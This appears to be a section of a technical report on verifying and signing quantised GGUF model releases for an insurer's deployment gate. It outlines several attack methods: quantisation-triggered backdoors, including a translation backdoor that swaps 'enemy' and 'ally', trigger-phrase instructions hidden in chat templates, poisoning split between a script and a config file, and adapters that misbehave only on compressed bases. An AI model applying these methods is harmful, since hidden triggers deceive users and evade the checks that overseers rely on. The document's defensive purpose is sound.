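source:       letter-model, digest 27be… (signed by the developer)
program:      llama.cpp b10448
build:        x86-64, gcc 14, contraction off
recipe:       number format of every tensor
calibration:  letters.imatrix, digest e04c…
other parts:  tokeniser 5d19…, chat template 90fa…
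output:       letter-model-Q4_K_M.gguf, digest c63a…
```

The record lets others test the claim that the file is a faithful copy. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log, so users could look up the result instead of repeating the conversion themselves. If an honest conversion can produce only one file, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy.

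If the publisher converted the weights to GGUF at full precision before compressing them, as bartowski did, the record should cover that step too. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for one model and got an identical file, which connected the copy to the developer's release.

None of the signing and provenance standards examined requires the calibration file or a usable description of the build environment. One draft standard records the conversion program's digest, which identifies the program, but someone with a different processor can't work out from it how to build an equivalent.

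For models it depends on, the insurer has the simpler option of downloading the developer's signed release, verifying it, running the conversion itself and signing the result, so that no volunteer is involved. It should still keep the conversion record, because someone may later need to check whether its conversion server was compromised.

### A malicious original

Rebuilding a GGUF file shows that it matches its source, so it can't reveal that the source was bad. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after a correct GGUF conversion.

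The attack exploits rounding. With a scale of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 is stored as 3, so an attacker can move a weight within that range without affecting the quantised model. The attacker first trains the model to misbehave, then estimates how far each weight can move without changing its stored value, and finally retrains the model to behave well while keeping the weights within those ranges. Tests of the published model find nothing wrong, but quantising it brings the bad behaviour back.

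GGUF makes this attack harder because it chooses each scale by looking at a whole block of weights, so moving one weight can affect the others. Egashira and colleagues used estimated ranges that preserved most of the codes, which was enough for the attack to work. They tested three models and nine GGUF formats. Their headline result was a gap of 88.7 percentage points in insecure code between the compressed and full-precision versions. Liu and Tsai did not get a working attack from the published code in a preliminary run on a small model, so the attack may take some skill to reproduce.

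Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to translation software in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. Their altered models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian. In tests at full precision, the models never translated "enemy" as "ally" or the reverse, but after compression they did so in up to 85% of cases. The messages were artificial, which may have made the behaviour easier to train, and the attack did not always work with a different compression method. Still, an organisation should test the compressed model it intends to run, even if the original passed every test.

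A malicious calibration file is a similar problem. The conversion record shows which file the converter used, and rebuilding with the same file gives the same result, but neither establishes that the file was harmless.

### A faithful copy that does not work

Some conversions break a model without any attacker being involved. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 downloads from Ollama's official library on programming tasks. Seven were essentially useless, solving at most 6 of 164 tasks. All seven were heavily compressed versions of small models.

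Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights, and every tensor matched. The files were what the conversion program was supposed to produce, so they would have passed both a signature check and a rebuild check. Four versions of one 3-billion-parameter model solved no tasks. When Patodiya added a calibration file to the conversion, three of them solved between 76 and 113 tasks. The same uncalibrated method worked on a smaller model from the same family, so knowing the method would not have been enough to predict the failure.

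A short test would have caught the problem. Patodiya's 15 programming tasks take about 30 seconds per model on a consumer graphics card and flagged all seven. The insurer could use 15 sample letters instead, and have its approver sign the test result together with the digest of the compressed file. The test should run on the same software and with the same chat template as the production server. Two other files that Patodiya tested came without a template and solved only 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks, compared with 98 and 101 when given the correct template.

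### Templates and partial signing

An attacker can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights by editing the chat template, which runs every time someone uses the model. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models, which inserted hidden instructions when a user's message contained a certain phrase. When the phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Questions without the phrase got normal answers. Hugging Face's security scans did not flag the altered files.

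A signature on the whole GGUF file covers the template stored in it, but a rebuild might not check the template. In their trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors, because the conversion program writes local folder names into the header and these differ between machines. The template is also in the header, so a rebuilder who compared only the tensors would miss a malicious template. The conversion record needs a separate digest for the template, and the rebuilder has to compare the template with the developer's original.

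That comparison also flags harmless changes. Many companies edit the template to add their own instructions, so the insurer should review its edited template once, sign it, and have the gate accept that exact version.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, studies attacks split between two files outside the model. One is a wrapper script that prepares the model's input and formats its output, and the other is a configuration file. When both are present in the right form, the script changes the model's answers. Neither file has to contain a readable trigger, so a scanner that inspects them separately can miss the attack.

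The tests covered 15 models and used harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. With only the weights or packaged program signed, the change still appeared in 75% to 82% of outputs from the five main models, compared with 91% to 100% before any defence. It's hard to see why signing other files would reduce the figure. The paper attributes results below 100% to the way the tests formatted, read or filtered the outputs, so signing probably had little to do with the drop.

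The paper's conclusion that signing the whole release blocks the attack is a deduction rather than an experimental result. It also assumes that the attacker made the change after signing.

Scripts also tend to change after release. The paper proposes checking the script's digest while the server is running and recording which version handled each request. In its tests, this added less than 0.5% to response time. The check needs a trusted digest to compare with, so it supplements a signature.

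### Adapters

Companies often customise a model with an adapter, a small file of changes that a server applies to a larger base model. The common kind, called LoRA, saves space by storing a large table of changes as the product of two narrow ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full set of changes would need about 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 16 need about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The insurer could keep one base model on its server and use separate adapters for motor, home and travel claims.

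The signature on a base model does not cover adapters, which can completely change the model's decisions. A gate that checks only the base model would accept any adapter from anyone.

Signing the base model and the adapter separately is better but can still miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built adapters that behave normally on a full-precision base model but misbehave once the owner compresses it. The adapters learn to respond to the small rounding errors that compression leaves in the weights. The attacker doesn't need to alter the base model or know exactly how the owner will compress it.

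Li and colleagues tested three uses, including an adapter that screens content for safety. On the compressed base model, the adapter labelled requests about a banned subject as safe. These labels had the usual format, so nothing in the format would have made the receiving software reject them.

One proposed defence is to run the same test inputs through the adapter twice, once with the full-precision base model and once with the compressed base that the company will use, and look for mistakes that appear only with the compressed one. The company has to repeat this test if it changes the compression settings. The insurer's approval of "motor-claims adapter, version 2" is therefore too vague. It should name the adapter, the compressed base model and the compression settings that the insurer tested together.

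### What the gate should require

The insurer needs a new signature after every transformation, and each signed record has to give the digest of what went in. Its letter-summary model might go through four steps:

| Step | What the insurer signs | Sources named in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the model | The GGUF file | The developer's signed release and the calibration file |
| Train an adapter | The adapter | The base model and the training data |
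| Assemble the release | A manifest of the GGUF file, adapter, tokeniser, template, scripts and settings | The signed record for each part |
| Test the release | The approver's statement | The digest of the assembled manifest |

At deployment, the gate checks the approver's signature and compares every file with the assembled manifest. It can then follow the records back to the developer's release. The insurer can repeat the conversion once and sign the result, so the gate doesn't have to repeat it at each deployment.

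The gate should also check that the server's start-up settings use the signed parts. Some serving programs let an administrator supply a different template or adapter in the start-up command, which would bypass the signed one without changing any file.

Some programs compress the weights as they load them. The files on disk then match the developer's signature, but the model in memory is a compressed version that nobody has signed. The insurer can deal with this by including the compression setting in the manifest and testing the model with that setting on.

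The links between records are also useful after a model is in service. If the developer announces that its March release contained a backdoor, its list of bad digests won't include the insurer's GGUF file, because the developer has never seen that file. The insurer can search its own records for the March release's digest, find every compressed copy and adapter that came from that release, and stop the servers that use them.
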